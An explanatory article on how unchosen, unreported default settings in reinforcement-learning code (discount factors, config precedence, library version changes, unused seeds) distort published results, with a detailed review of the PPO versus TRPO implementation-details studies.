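# Hidden default parameters in research code: how they change reinforcement-learning results and how to audit them

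## How a research program gets its parameter values

A default is the value a parameter takes when the person running the code does not set it. A hidden default is a setting in research code that the experimenter never chose, that changes the reported result, and that the write-up leaves out. Every sizable program has defaults, and most do no harm. Defaults matter more in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, because its algorithms are sensitive to small choices and their results vary a good deal from one run to the next.

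### Reinforcement learning in brief

The agent is the program that learns. It acts in an environment, usually a simulated task such as an arcade game or a walking robot. At each step, the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An episode is one playthrough, which ends when the task ends or when the environment reaches its episode limit, a fixed number of steps after which it resets.

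The rewards of an episode add up to the return. Most algorithms do not maximise the plain sum. They shrink each reward according to how far off it lies, using a discount factor, written γ (gamma), between 0 and 1:

discounted return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A value function estimates how much discounted return an agent can expect from a given situation if it keeps to its policy, so the discount factor γ affects everything the agent learns. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that the best policy depends on γ, so two runs of one algorithm with different discount factors pursue different goals, and it is unclear which of the resulting policies is "better".

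In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn or act in one environment. Research benchmarks usually use the cooperative version, in which each agent observes only part of the environment and all agents receive a single shared reward.

Three algorithms will come up again and again:

- DQN (Deep Q-Network) trains a neural network to estimate the value of each available action; it became famous in 2015 for playing Atari games at superhuman levels.
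- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) adjusts the policy directly and limits how far any one update can move it.
- QMIX trains a value network for each cooperating agent, plus a further network that mixes their outputs into one value for the team's joint action.

### Hyperparameters and borrowed code

A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate, the discount factor or the size of the network, unlike the network weights, which training adjusts. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues call an algorithm "fully specified" once every hyperparameter has a value, whether from tuning, a default or some automatic procedure. A program needs all of these values to run, so every run is fully specified, even when the paper describes only half the settings.

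*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that both the hyperparameters that matter most and their best values change with the environment. Most libraries provide one default configuration per algorithm, which can perform much worse than values tuned for the task. These defaults are acceptable compromises as long as researchers don't treat them as part of the algorithm itself.

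People do make that mistake, partly because few researchers write their code from scratch. The PPO implementation in Stable-Baselines3, a library of ready-made algorithms, includes a note that it borrows code from three earlier repositories, which are named in *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*. Much of the work in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning builds on one codebase, PyMARL. *The Extended PyMARL Codebase for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes EPyMARL, which adds algorithms and environments to PyMARL, and the *HGCN MIX* repository adds a new method to the same codebase. The README files of EPyMARL's *Extended Python MARL framework* and of *HGCN MIX* both contain the sentence "The config files act as defaults for an algorithm or environment."

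Copying code like this is sensible because it saves months and puts methods on a common footing. But the settings come with the code, and they are easiest to overlook in the baseline, the existing method against which a researcher compares a new one. Patterson and colleagues consider it reasonable to run a released codebase on its defaults to compare two software packages as shipped, but this is a poor basis for saying that one algorithm beats another. In their example, a new method looks much better than a freely available DQN on Lunar Lander, a small spacecraft-landing task, when DQN still uses hyperparameters tuned for another problem. Once they tune DQN for Lunar Lander, its performance improves greatly and the new method's apparent advantage disappears.

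### Where one value comes from

In a typical program, the discount factor can be set in at least six places. A setting that replaces an earlier one is called an override.

The first source of parameter values is the function signature, the part of the code that declares which arguments a function accepts. In Stable-Baselines3, the signature for PPO contains the default `gamma: float = 0.99`. Only the policy and the environment have no default, so a researcher can start a PPO run by specifying those two and leaving the other 24 arguments unset.

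Larger projects keep their settings in configuration files, plain text files of names and values. *The Extended PyMARL Codebase for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a general file, `default.yaml`, and one file per algorithm, whose entries overwrite those in the general file. Its sample file for an algorithm called IA2C contains the learning rate, the network size, the buffer size and about twenty other settings, but not the discount factor, γ, which is set elsewhere.

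Some projects add a file or entry for each environment. RL Baselines3 Zoo, a collection of tuned settings for Stable-Baselines3, lists environments under each algorithm. If an environment is missing from the list, the program can fall back on an entry called `default`. According to RL Baselines3 Zoo's *Configuration*, it then prints "Using 'default' hyperparameters". This message is better than none, but it is easy to miss in a long log.

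The environment also has its own settings. Many researchers load environments through a library called Gymnasium. Gymnasium's *Make and register* explains that these environments come "pre-wrapped with several important wrappers". A wrapper is a layer of code around the environment that changes what passes between it and the agent. Whoever registers an environment can also set a limit on episode length. In the Gymnasium source code, the registered limit applies unless the caller passes a different one, and passing −1 removes it. A researcher who gives only the environment's name gets whatever settings were registered with it.

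Wrappers can contain a second discount factor. Gymnasium's *Reward Wrappers* include a wrapper that rescales rewards using a running discounted sum, with its own γ of 0.99 by default. Changing the agent's γ does not change the wrapper's γ unless the code links them. RL Baselines3 Zoo links the two for the normalisation wrapper it uses, which suggests that its developers knew about this problem.

Next, the researcher types overrides on the command line at launch. The danger here is copying a command along with its overrides. The EPyMARL README gives two example commands for the same algorithm on the same foraging task, one with an episode limit of 25 steps and the other 50. Both work, and a newcomer could paste either.

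Parameter values also come from libraries, whose defaults change between versions. When Stable-Baselines3 released version 2.3.0 in March 2024, it changed the default hyperparameters of DDPG, TD3 and DQN. For TD3, the batch size went from 100 to 256, and training went from once per episode to once per step, according to Stable-Baselines3's *Changelog* (2024). An unchanged script that set none of these values would have trained differently after the upgrade. One release of RL Baselines3 Zoo also lowered the discount factor γ for two algorithms on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, to make results more consistent. Defaults also differ between libraries. Atari environments have an option to end the episode when the player loses a life, which can change scores a great deal. Castro found it off by default in two popular libraries and on in two others.

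### Which setting wins

When a parameter is set in more than one place, the last value set usually applies, and the documentation for good tools gives the order. In NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's toolkit for reinforcement-learning environments, values in `env.yaml` override those in the server configuration files, and command-line values override both, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration Management*.

Which value comes last depends on the tool, however. Hydra, a program that assembles one configuration from many files, uses the value from the last file when several define the same one, according to its page *The Defaults List*. But the order of the files changed between versions. Hydra's *Changes to default composition order* gives an example in which the main file sets x to 10 and a secondary file sets x to 20. Version 1.0 produces 20 and version 1.1 produces 10, so someone reading the two files cannot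 tell what x was without knowing which version ran. The developers added a warning for people moving to the new version, and they advise comparing the final configuration under both.

The effective configuration is the full set of values a program uses in a given run, after every file, flag and library default has taken effect. No single file contains it. Hydra can print the configuration it has assembled, which includes most of these values, but the printout omits library function defaults that the configuration doesn't mention.

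### An invented example

In a made-up but realistic case, a team trains a PPO agent to run a simulated warehouse. The appendix of their paper lists the discount factor as 0.99 because the library's documentation and the project's general configuration file both give that value. Nobody remembers that the repository also contains an algorithm-specific configuration file, which a former colleague wrote for a task with very short episodes.

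| Where the value could be set | What is there | γ after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Function signature in the library | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| General configuration file | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Algorithm-specific file, forgotten | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Environment registration | an episode limit, no γ | 0.95 |
| Command line | a random seed, no γ | 0.95 |

The gap between 0.99 and 0.95 matters because the discount compounds. A reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37, under the published setting and 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.006, under the effective one. Half of the total weight on future rewards falls within about the next 69 steps when γ is 0.99, and within about the next 14 when γ is 0.95.

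Suppose the agent can collect 1 point now or 10 points 100 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delayed reward is worth about 3.7, so the agent should wait. With 0.95, it is worth about 0.06, and a perfectly trained agent will take the single point every time. The team would conclude that PPO struggles with long-range planning in warehouses, when they had trained the agent to disregard distant rewards.

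### Why nobody notices

The run finishes normally. A discount factor (γ) of 0.95 is valid, and many published papers use similar values, so no check could reject it. The PPO code in Stable-Baselines3 stops if the batch size is 1, which would lead to invalid numbers, and warns if the batches do not divide evenly into the collected data. A wrong γ causes neither problem, and the learning curve still rises as expected.

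Readers also can't tell from the score which discount factor γ a program used. Castro notes that performance on Atari is normally measured by the undiscounted return, which does not include γ. Patterson and colleagues argue that when the task itself has no discount, γ is internal to the agent and the score should not depend on it. This makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, but it also means that the warehouse team's results table would have the same units and roughly the same range at either setting of γ, and only the scores would differ.

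The results could differ by a lot. *SoK* (2026), a study of pitfalls in reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, trained PPO on MiniCAGE, a simulated network-defence task, first with the Stable-Baselines3 defaults and then with one value changed at a time, including the discount factor. Single changes produced drastically different performance at 2.5 million steps. By then the default run had levelled off, while the run with the changed discount factor was still improving and was more variable. Nothing in the second curve alone would have suggested a problem, and the warehouse team, who believe they ran 0.99, have no other run to compare with theirs.

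Random variation between runs can hide the remaining errors. A seed is the number that initialises a program's random generator, and researchers normally average the results of several seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with identical settings and only the seed changed. The averages of two groups of five runs differed significantly on a standard test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). This is one task and one way of splitting ten runs, so the exact p-value deserves little weight. The paper also reports an average score of 3,043 for PPO on HalfCheetah, with a 95% interval from 1,920 to 4,165. If a forgotten file lowered the score by a third, the result would still fall inside that interval, and the obvious explanation would be bad luck with the seeds.

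Noise does not always hide the effect of a wrong parameter value. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, Henderson and colleagues got an interval of only 2,854 to 3,076 for TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, and anyone who knew the expected score would easily notice a loss of a third. Running more seeds also narrows the interval, and Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases. But if the configuration is wrong, running more seeds only gives a more precise measurement of it, because every run reads the same forgotten file.

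Whether a team investigates a low score also depends on which method received it. If γ = 0.95 had hurt the team's own new method, they would probably have spent a week looking for the cause. If the forgotten file had applied only to the baseline, they would have welcomed the low score because it made their method look better. Patterson and colleagues observe that designers typically spend months tuning their own algorithm, while baselines usually get no such attention.

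## What makes a default hidden

The warehouse team's discount factor of 0.95 meets all three conditions for a hidden default: nobody on the team chose it, their paper does not report it, and another reasonable value would have changed their result.

A hidden default differs from an unreported code-level optimisation, which is an implementation choice that improves performance but is not part of the algorithm as described. For example, a researcher might try several ways of rescaling rewards, keep the one that scores best and never mention it. Readers are no better informed than they would be with a hidden default, but the researcher could explain the choice if asked. Authors can't disclose a hidden default because they don't know about it. An unreported optimisation can become a hidden default when a second team copies the repository, because nobody on that team chose the value.

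Choosing a default is a matter of degree. Someone who looks up a library's default, considers whether it suits the task and keeps it has made a choice, unlike someone who never knew the parameter existed. Many researchers fall in between, knowing there is a default learning rate and trusting the developers to have picked a decent one. *Code Smells for Machine Learning Applications* (2022), a catalogue of 22 coding habits that tend to cause trouble, recommends setting hyperparameters explicitly, partly because defaults may not suit the problem. That makes the value easy to see, but a researcher can still type in a default without thinking about it.

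A default is hidden when its value isn't reported alongside the result. If the value is reported, readers can object to it, however poor it is. Documenting it in a library's manual is not enough. For example, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a library that trains language models, explains that its version of the GRPO algorithm omits a penalty in the original formulation by setting the penalty's weight, β, to 0 by default, and gives the reasons. But if authors use this default, write only that they trained with GRPO, and cite the original paper, their readers will assume the penalty was included.

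The definition requires the value to be consequential because it would otherwise cover settings such as the log folder and progress bar. It considers only reasonable alternatives, meaning values that a competent researcher might have used for the same experiment, such as another library's default. A learning rate of 1,000 is not a reasonable alternative because it would ruin almost any run.

### When a difference counts

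A changed score does not show that a setting matters, since scores also change from run to run. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, separate the two effects by writing a measured score as

Y = μ + D + ε

Here μ is the expected score when someone runs the experiment as specified, D is the shift caused by departing from that specification, and ε is random variation that averages to zero. Averaging over more runs does not remove D. A forgotten configuration file that contradicts the paper contributes to D. If the paper never specified a parameter's value, each reasonable setting has its own μ, and the default matters when these expected scores differ enough to change the result.

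Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately corrupted a single value passing between the environment and the training code. On HalfCheetah, this changed the final return by a median of 85 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 146. Even a trivial change to one number can therefore look like a real effect when only one pair of runs is compared.

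### Misconfigurations, bugs and dead parameters

Small changes to the warehouse story put it in a different category each time.

| What happened | Category |
|---|---|
| Nobody set γ, a forgotten file made it 0.95, the paper omits it and the score depends on it | Hidden default |
| The same, but the appendix gives γ as 0.95 | Documented default |
| The team typed `gama=0.99` and the program ignored the misspelt name | Misconfiguration |
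| The team rescaled rewards to raise the score and left this out of the paper | Unreported code-level optimisation |
| γ was 0.99, but the code applied it twice per step, giving about 0.98 | Bug |
| The γ in the configuration file had no effect because the training code contained a fixed 0.95 | Dead parameter |
| Only the seed differed | Plain randomness |

The categories overlap. In the original story, the appendix listed 0.99 but the program used 0.95, so the value was also a misconfiguration, meaning a setting that differs from what the experimenter intended or reported. A default can also change which experiment is run. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a default made a language-model evaluation measure the wrong condition.

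Some authors use "misconfiguration" more broadly. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) distinguishes misconfiguration from coding bugs but includes poor choices, such as a learning rate that is too low. The narrower meaning works better for judging published results, because a poor learning rate that the authors intended and reported doesn't mislead readers about what was run.

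A bug is code that does not do what its author meant. Gou and Lu found one in the code that records episode statistics in Gymnasium 1.3. In one of the library's modes for restarting environments, the code dropped the first reward of every episode after an environment's first. The developers fixed the bug in version 1.4. Like a hidden default, it raised no error and nobody chose it, but nobody would defend dropping the first reward as a reasonable setting. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) documents similar defects. A default can also trigger a bug by selecting the mode that contains it.

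A dead parameter is a configuration setting that has no effect on the run when changed. Until version 2.1.0 of Stable-Baselines3, a variant of PPO in its companion package ignored the argument that set how many recent episodes to average in its logged scores. A dead training parameter does more damage, because a team might try five values, see only seed noise and report that their method is robust to the setting. The program would be using some other value, quite likely a hidden default.

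A dead parameter, one that has no effect on the result, is not always a mistake. For example, the weight on a penalty should have no effect when the penalty is switched off. But listing that weight in a paper as though it had shaped the result is misleading.

### A seed that seeds nothing

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, train teams of agents in StarCraft battles and on simulated robots. They label the three runs of each configuration as seeds 1, 2 and 3. They disclose in an appendix that this number only labels the runs and seeds a training curriculum that none of the reported experiments uses. It is not passed to the random generators in Python, NumPy, PyTorch, CUDA (the software layer for NVIDIA graphics cards) or the environments, so it has no effect on the reported experiments.

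When a seed works, its effect is visible in the learning curves. In *GzDRL* (2026), the curves of five PPO runs of a simulated hovering task coincided when the runs shared a seed and spread widely when the seeds differed. Making runs repeatable can take several settings. The example function in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seeds Python, NumPy, PyTorch and the graphics cards separately, then offers a switch for deterministic operations, which can slow training and may not cover everything.

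The unused seed is not a hidden default, because Shmueli and Shperberg report it and it does not bias their scores. Each run still started from its own random numbers, so the three runs are independent samples, and their mean and standard deviation can be interpreted as usual. In the equation above, the seed affects ε but not D. They call the unused seed "a defect of the implementation, not of the protocol", which seems right. Nobody can replay a particular run to investigate it, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* does not require identical runs for reproducibility, only that researchers can trace the experiment, measure the variance and reach conclusions that do not depend on one lucky seed.

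The conclusion would be different if the environments had fallen back on a fixed built-in seed, so that all three runs faced the same sequence of battles. The runs would then have been less independent than they appeared, the reported spread could have been too small, and another built-in seed could have given a different average. If the authors hadn't noticed, that built-in seed would have been a hidden default. Whether an ignored setting leads to a hidden default therefore depends on what the program does instead.

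### The same settings on a slower machine

Results can change even when every listed hyperparameter stays the same. In *Cleanba*, Huang, Weng and colleagues (2024) studied IMPALA, an algorithm in which actors play the game and collect experience while a learner updates the policy in parallel. A new policy can therefore reach an actor halfway through a trajectory (a stretch of recorded play). How often this happens depends on hardware speed.

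Huang and colleagues designed an experiment to magnify the effect. They cut the batch from 32 trajectories to 8, lengthened each trajectory from 20 steps to 240 and ran 80 actor threads. In a second set of runs, they kept these settings but paused the learner for one second after each update to imitate a slower machine. Actors changed policy 12 or 13 times per trajectory on average in the normal runs, compared with about once in the delayed runs. The learning curves of the two sets differed noticeably across ten seeds.

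Thread timing is partly random, but randomness alone doesn't explain the gap between the two groups of ten runs, because the speed of the learner changes how a typical run behaves. The number of policy changes per trajectory isn't strictly a default, because IMPALA has no parameter for it that a researcher could set or look up.

The number of actor threads is a parameter that also affects how often the policy changes during a trajectory. With 40 threads instead of 80, the policy changed about eight times per trajectory. Huang and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the number of actors as a hyperparameter, because it also determines how many copies of the environment run. They recommend splitting it into the number of environments and the number of CPUs. A thread count that a researcher leaves alone and doesn't report can be a hidden default. Machine speed falls outside the definition,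 although it can distort a comparison just as much.

The experiment used one environment and deliberately exaggerated settings, so it shows that the effect exists but not how much it degrades ordinary results. More realistic evidence comes from moolib, another library that implements IMPALA, whose learning curves could differ considerably between two hardware setups with the same hyperparameters. Huang and colleagues' own system makes the actors and the learner wait for each other, so after the first few rounds the learner always trains on data from the second-latest policy. A slower machine then takes longer but doesn't change which data the learner receives.

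### A value in a file the paper points to

Li, Amir and Prorok (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Environment Co-Design with Diffusion Models*, train agents while also optimising the layout of their environment, such as the shelves in a warehouse. Their appendix lists 17 settings for MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, across three tasks. For the rest, they refer readers to the configuration files in their public code. The list is fairly detailed, but it is debatable whether pointing to those files counts as disclosing the remaining settings.

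A sensible test is whether a reader who follows the pointer arrives at the value the program used. The reader needs a fixed version of the repository, because files can change after publication, and the launch command, because an override may have replaced the value in the file. The reader also needs library versions for any parameter the files leave out. A pointer with all of this is close to full disclosure, much closer than a bare link to a repository.

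Conference rules can be stricter. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) includes a completed checklist with a question on whether the authors disclose everything needed to reproduce the main results, to the extent that it affects the main claims, "regardless of whether the code and data are provided or not". Under that rule, a setting that affects a main claim belongs in the paper or its appendix. This rule is better, since a pointer is enough for minor settings. But authors can follow it only if they know which settings matter, and with a hidden default they don't. Inherited code makes this harder. Part of Li and colleagues' code is a fork, or modified copy, of a project that was itself a fork, so a reader can't easily tell which values they considered and which came with the copy.

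### A default that changes between releases

Stable-Baselines3 2.3.0, which changed the TD3 defaults, also cut DQN's warm-up period, the steps it collects before learning starts, from 50,000 steps to 100. The old value came from the usual Atari settings, where runs last millions of steps and the delay hardly matters. In a 100,000-step experiment on a small task, however, the old default would keep the agent from learning for half of the run. "DQN with the default settings of Stable-Baselines3" can therefore refer to either setting, depending on the version.

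Under the definition, authors who name the library and its exact version, and say that they kept its defaults, have disclosed the values, although readers must look them up. If they omit the version, and a default that changed between versions affects their result, that default is hidden. Even when authors know which defaults they used, people who rerun the code may get different ones. Shmueli and Shperberg disclose that their list of required libraries does not fix the versions, so a later installation could use different versions.

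Other machine-learning libraries have the same problem. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) gives the example of scikit-learn, a classical machine-learning library that changed the default of its `gamma` parameter (unrelated to the discount factor) from `auto` to `scale` in version 0.22. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) cites a study by Montandon and colleagues, who found that changes to default arguments in scikit-learn affected 35% of the client projects they analysed.

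### Why published code is not enough

A repository shows what a program can do, but not which settings produced a reported result. Suppose a paper gives a learning rate of 0.0001 while its code defaults to 0.001. The paper is wrong if the authors ran the code as published. If they overrode the value at launch, the paper is right and the default did not affect the reported result. A reader can't determine which happened from the paper and code alone.

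*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real mismatches between papers and their code. It does not count a default that differs from the paper as a mismatch if users can set the code to the paper's values. This rule makes sense for checking whether the code implements the published method, but it can miss hidden defaults, because code that supports both values does not show which one produced the published number.

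Even complete code takes work to interpret. Wang and colleagues had people try to reproduce 1,463 results from 36 machine-learning papers with official code. For 183 results, the code ran but gave numbers incompatible with the published ones. Another 186 could not be run because of missing files, software dependencies or defects. The researchers then asked AI agents to reproduce the 1,029 results that people had reproduced. The agents succeeded 76.4% of the time on average when given the paper and the original code, and 92.6% when also given repaired code, a working software environment, launch scripts and a guide to the settings and decisions. With these additions, the gap between the best and worst of the four models shrank from 21.6 to 3.9 percentage points.

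When only the original code was available, success depended heavily on who was reading it. Undocumented settings explain only part of this, since removing the repaired code or the software environment reduced the agents' performance most.

Hidden defaults are also hard to find by comparing a paper with its code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested 22 language models on this task, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real mismatches, though newer models may well do better. The models struggled particularly with details that the paper omits. A checker can compare a wrong learning rate in the paper with the one in the code, but if the paper gives none, the checker has to recognise that an ordinary-looking line of code should have been reported.

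## Unreported algorithm settings: the case of PPO and TRPO

PPO is the best-studied case of an algorithm whose code includes settings that its paper doesn't describe. Researchers have compared its formulas with its code, switched the extra settings on and off, and measured the difference. They found that much of PPO's advantage over its predecessor, TRPO, came from those settings.

### What the formulas contain

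PPO and TRPO are both policy-gradient methods. The policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions with good outcomes become more likely. The advantage, written Âₜ, estimates how much better the action at step t was than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation. In the simplest version, the agent plays for a while and the program then moves the weights in the direction

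ĝ = averageₜ [ ∇ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) · Âₜ ]

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights, sₜ for the situation at step t, aₜ for the action taken, and πθ(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability that the policy gave that action. The gradient ∇ is the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability fastest, so the update makes an action more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

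The difficulty is that the old policy collected the data. After a large change to the weights, the advantages no longer describe the situations that the new policy will meet, and one oversized step can ruin a good policy. TRPO and PPO both track the change with a ratio:

ρₜ = πθ(aₜ | sₜ) / πold(aₜ | sₜ)

The policy that collected the data is πold, so ρₜ starts at 1 and moves away from it as training changes the weights. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, introduced TRPO, which solves this problem at each update:

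maximise averageₜ [ ρₜ Âₜ ] subject to averageₜ [ KL(πold(· | sₜ), πθ(· | sₜ)) ] ≤ δ

The dot means "all actions". KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q, it is the sum over actions of p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a)), which is zero when the two are identical. The number δ (delta) sets how far the policy may move in one update, and the policies within that distance form the trust region. The theory behind TRPO requires a limit on the divergence in every state, but that is impractical to enforce, so the algorithm limits the average instead.

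Even the average is costly to enforce. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dropped the constraint and changed the objective, giving PPO:

maximise averageₜ [ min( ρₜ Âₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Âₜ ) ]

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. A common value for ε (epsilon) is 0.2. Suppose training raises an action's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, so the ratio is 1.5. If the advantage is +2, the unclipped term is 3 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum is 2.4, and making the action even more likely doesn't increase it. If the advantage is −2, the terms are −3 and −2.4, and the minimum is −3, so clipping doesn't reduce the penalty.

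PPO also trains a value function by reducing the squared error (V − Vtarget)² between its estimate V and a target computed from the rewards. A reader could implement PPO from these formulas alone, but the program would probably score well below the implementation that most people use.

### What the code adds

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared the PPO paper with OpenAI Baselines, the company's public collection of reinforcement-learning code. They found nine code-level optimisations that the paper omits or barely describes. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) gives a longer list, with links to the lines of code. The main ones are these:

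| Setting | What the code does | Value in OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
| Value-function clipping | Limits how far a value estimate moves from its previous value | The same ε as the policy |
| Reward scaling | Divides each reward by the running standard deviation of a discounted sum of rewards | Uses the discount factor γ |
| Reward clipping | Cuts off extreme rewards | Usually ±5 or ±10 |
| Observation normalisation | Shifts and rescales each input to mean 0 and variance 1, then cuts off extremes | Usually ±10 |
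| Orthogonal initialisation | Starts each layer with weights at right angles to one another, times a scale | √2 for hidden layers, 0.01 for the policy's output, 1 for the value output |
| Learning-rate annealing | Lowers the learning rate steadily to zero | From 0.0003 on robot tasks |
| Gradient clipping | Shrinks any update direction whose overall length exceeds a threshold | 0.5 |

Some of these settings depend on each other. With value clipping, the error becomes the larger of two numbers, one computed from the new estimate V and the other from V held within ε of the old estimate. If the old estimate is 10, the target is 14 and ε = 0.2, then once V passes 10.2, the second number is larger and no longer changes with V, so that example stops pushing V towards 14. A limit of 0.2 per update is very tight when returns run into the thousands, but mild when reward scaling has shrunk them. Copying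 the value-clipping code without reward scaling therefore changes its effect.

Other settings are harder to spot. Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into weight changes, adds a small constant to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. OpenAI's PPO sets this constant to 10⁻⁵, while the default is 10⁻⁸ in PyTorch and 10⁻⁷ in TensorFlow. According to the ICLR Blog Track, the PPO paper doesn't mention the constant and the code offers no option to change it. This probably does no harm, because Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) varied the constant in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* and found no difference.

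OpenAI also kept changing its code, releasing the original version in July 2017, a rewrite called `ppo2` that November, and further revisions until January 2020. On the Atari game Breakout, the 2017 paper reported a score of 274.8, the October 2018 benchmark gave 114.3, and the last revision reaches about 409. Scores for "OpenAI's PPO" on this game therefore differ by a factor of more than three. The PPO versions in Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL, another widely used library, were built to match the last revision closely.

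People who had never considered OpenAI's unreported optimisations adopted them through those libraries as hidden defaults. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the corresponding TRPO baselines lacked these optimisations, so anyone who compared the two packages was comparing settings as well as algorithms.

### One algorithm in two codebases

The first strong evidence that unreported settings mattered came from TRPO. In 2017, Henderson and colleagues ran the implementations in OpenAI Baselines and rllab, an older research library, with what they described as the same hyperparameters. On HalfCheetah, rllab averaged 3,576 and Baselines 1,046. On Hopper the order reversed, with 2,021 for rllab and 2,965 for Baselines, so researchers could not have solved the problem by choosing the better codebase.

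According to the paper's supplement, the hyperparameters differed slightly. The TensorFlow version of rllab offered only a linear value function, while Baselines used a neural network. In one comparison, Henderson and colleagues also gave rllab 20,000 steps of experience per update instead of the default 5,000. If they did the same for these averages, the rllab agents had four times as much experience as the Baselines agents, because both codebases ran for 500 updates. Much of the gap on HalfCheetah may therefore come from the difference in the amount of data.

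A separate set of runs, all stopped after two million steps, removes that doubt and adds the code from the original TRPO paper. With the same small policy network, HalfCheetah scores averaged 1,939 for the original code, 834 for rllab and 205 for Baselines. On Hopper, the averages were 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828. The gaps changed size, but rllab still scored higher than Baselines on HalfCheetah and lower on Hopper.

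In the same study, PPO averaged 3,043 on HalfCheetah, about 2,000 points above the Baselines implementation of TRPO (1,046) and about 500 below the rllab implementation (3,576). PPO's interval was wide, so the 500-point loss means little, but the 2,000-point win would have looked convincing in a paper that compared PPO only with the Baselines version.

Henderson and colleagues measured how much results differed between codebases but did not trace the differences to particular lines of code. Rao, Aljalbout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice*, later listed some of the implementation differences. Baselines uses orthogonal initialisation, while SpinningUp, OpenAI's teaching library, uses TensorFlow's default. Baselines and rllab normalise observations, but SpinningUp does not. Of the four codebases they checked, only Baselines clips gradients or lowers the learning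 rate over time.

### Separating PPO from its settings

Engstrom and colleagues investigated how much of PPO's lead came from the algorithm. They trained PPO with all 16 on-off combinations of four optimisations (value clipping, reward scaling, a special initialisation and learning-rate annealing), and picked the best learning rate for each combination. They ran these tests on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and Humanoid, a three-dimensional human figure. PPO reached its highest scores only with reward scaling, annealing and the special initialisation. They lacked the computing power to test the other five optimisations the same way.

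Their main experiment tested PPO and TRPO, each with and without PPO's optimisations. PPO-M ("minimal") is PPO without them, and TRPO+ is TRPO with them added. Each score below is an average over at least 80 trained agents, whereas Henderson and colleagues used five runs per result.

| Version | Optimisations | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
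| PPO-M | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO+ | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

Standard PPO outscores plain TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without its optimisations, PPO scores 56 points below TRPO on Walker2d, 99 above it on Hopper and 88 above it on Humanoid. The 95% intervals overlap on Walker2d and Hopper. By this comparison, the optimisations explain all of PPO's lead on Walker2d, about 80% on Hopper and 60% on Humanoid.

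Adding the optimisations to TRPO first changes the shares. They then close about half the gap on Walker2d and 90% of it on Hopper, and on Humanoid they make TRPO score higher than PPO. No single split is correct, because the optimisations help one algorithm more than the other. In either order, they account for more than half of PPO's lead on every task, so Engstrom and colleagues' conclusion that code-level optimisations produced most of PPO's gain over TRPO holds.

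"Implementation Matters in Deep RL" goes too far in also concluding that the choice of core algorithm has no significant effect once the settings match. On Humanoid, TRPO+ beat PPO by 224 points, and their confidence intervals were far apart. Tuning may explain part of this gap. The TRPO+ experiments included a search over which optimisations to use and added a schedule for the KL limit, while PPO used the Baselines optimisations unchanged. The paper's published settings also list PPO's gradient clipping as −1, which presumably means off, although its description of the Baselines code gives a threshold of 0.5.

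The ICLR Blog Track identifies the code used in the experiment as `ppo2`, a rewrite that appeared four months after the 2017 PPO paper. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about the program that researchers downloaded and used as a baseline for years, but weaker evidence about the curves in the paper, which came from the earlier version.

### PPO without clipping

Engstrom and colleagues removed clipping, which was supposed to be PPO's main idea, by setting ε to 10³², and searched for the best combination of the other settings. The unclipped version scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. It beat PPO-M, which has clipping but no optimisations, on all three tasks. It scored about the same as full PPO on Hopper and Humanoid and 13% lower on Walker2d.

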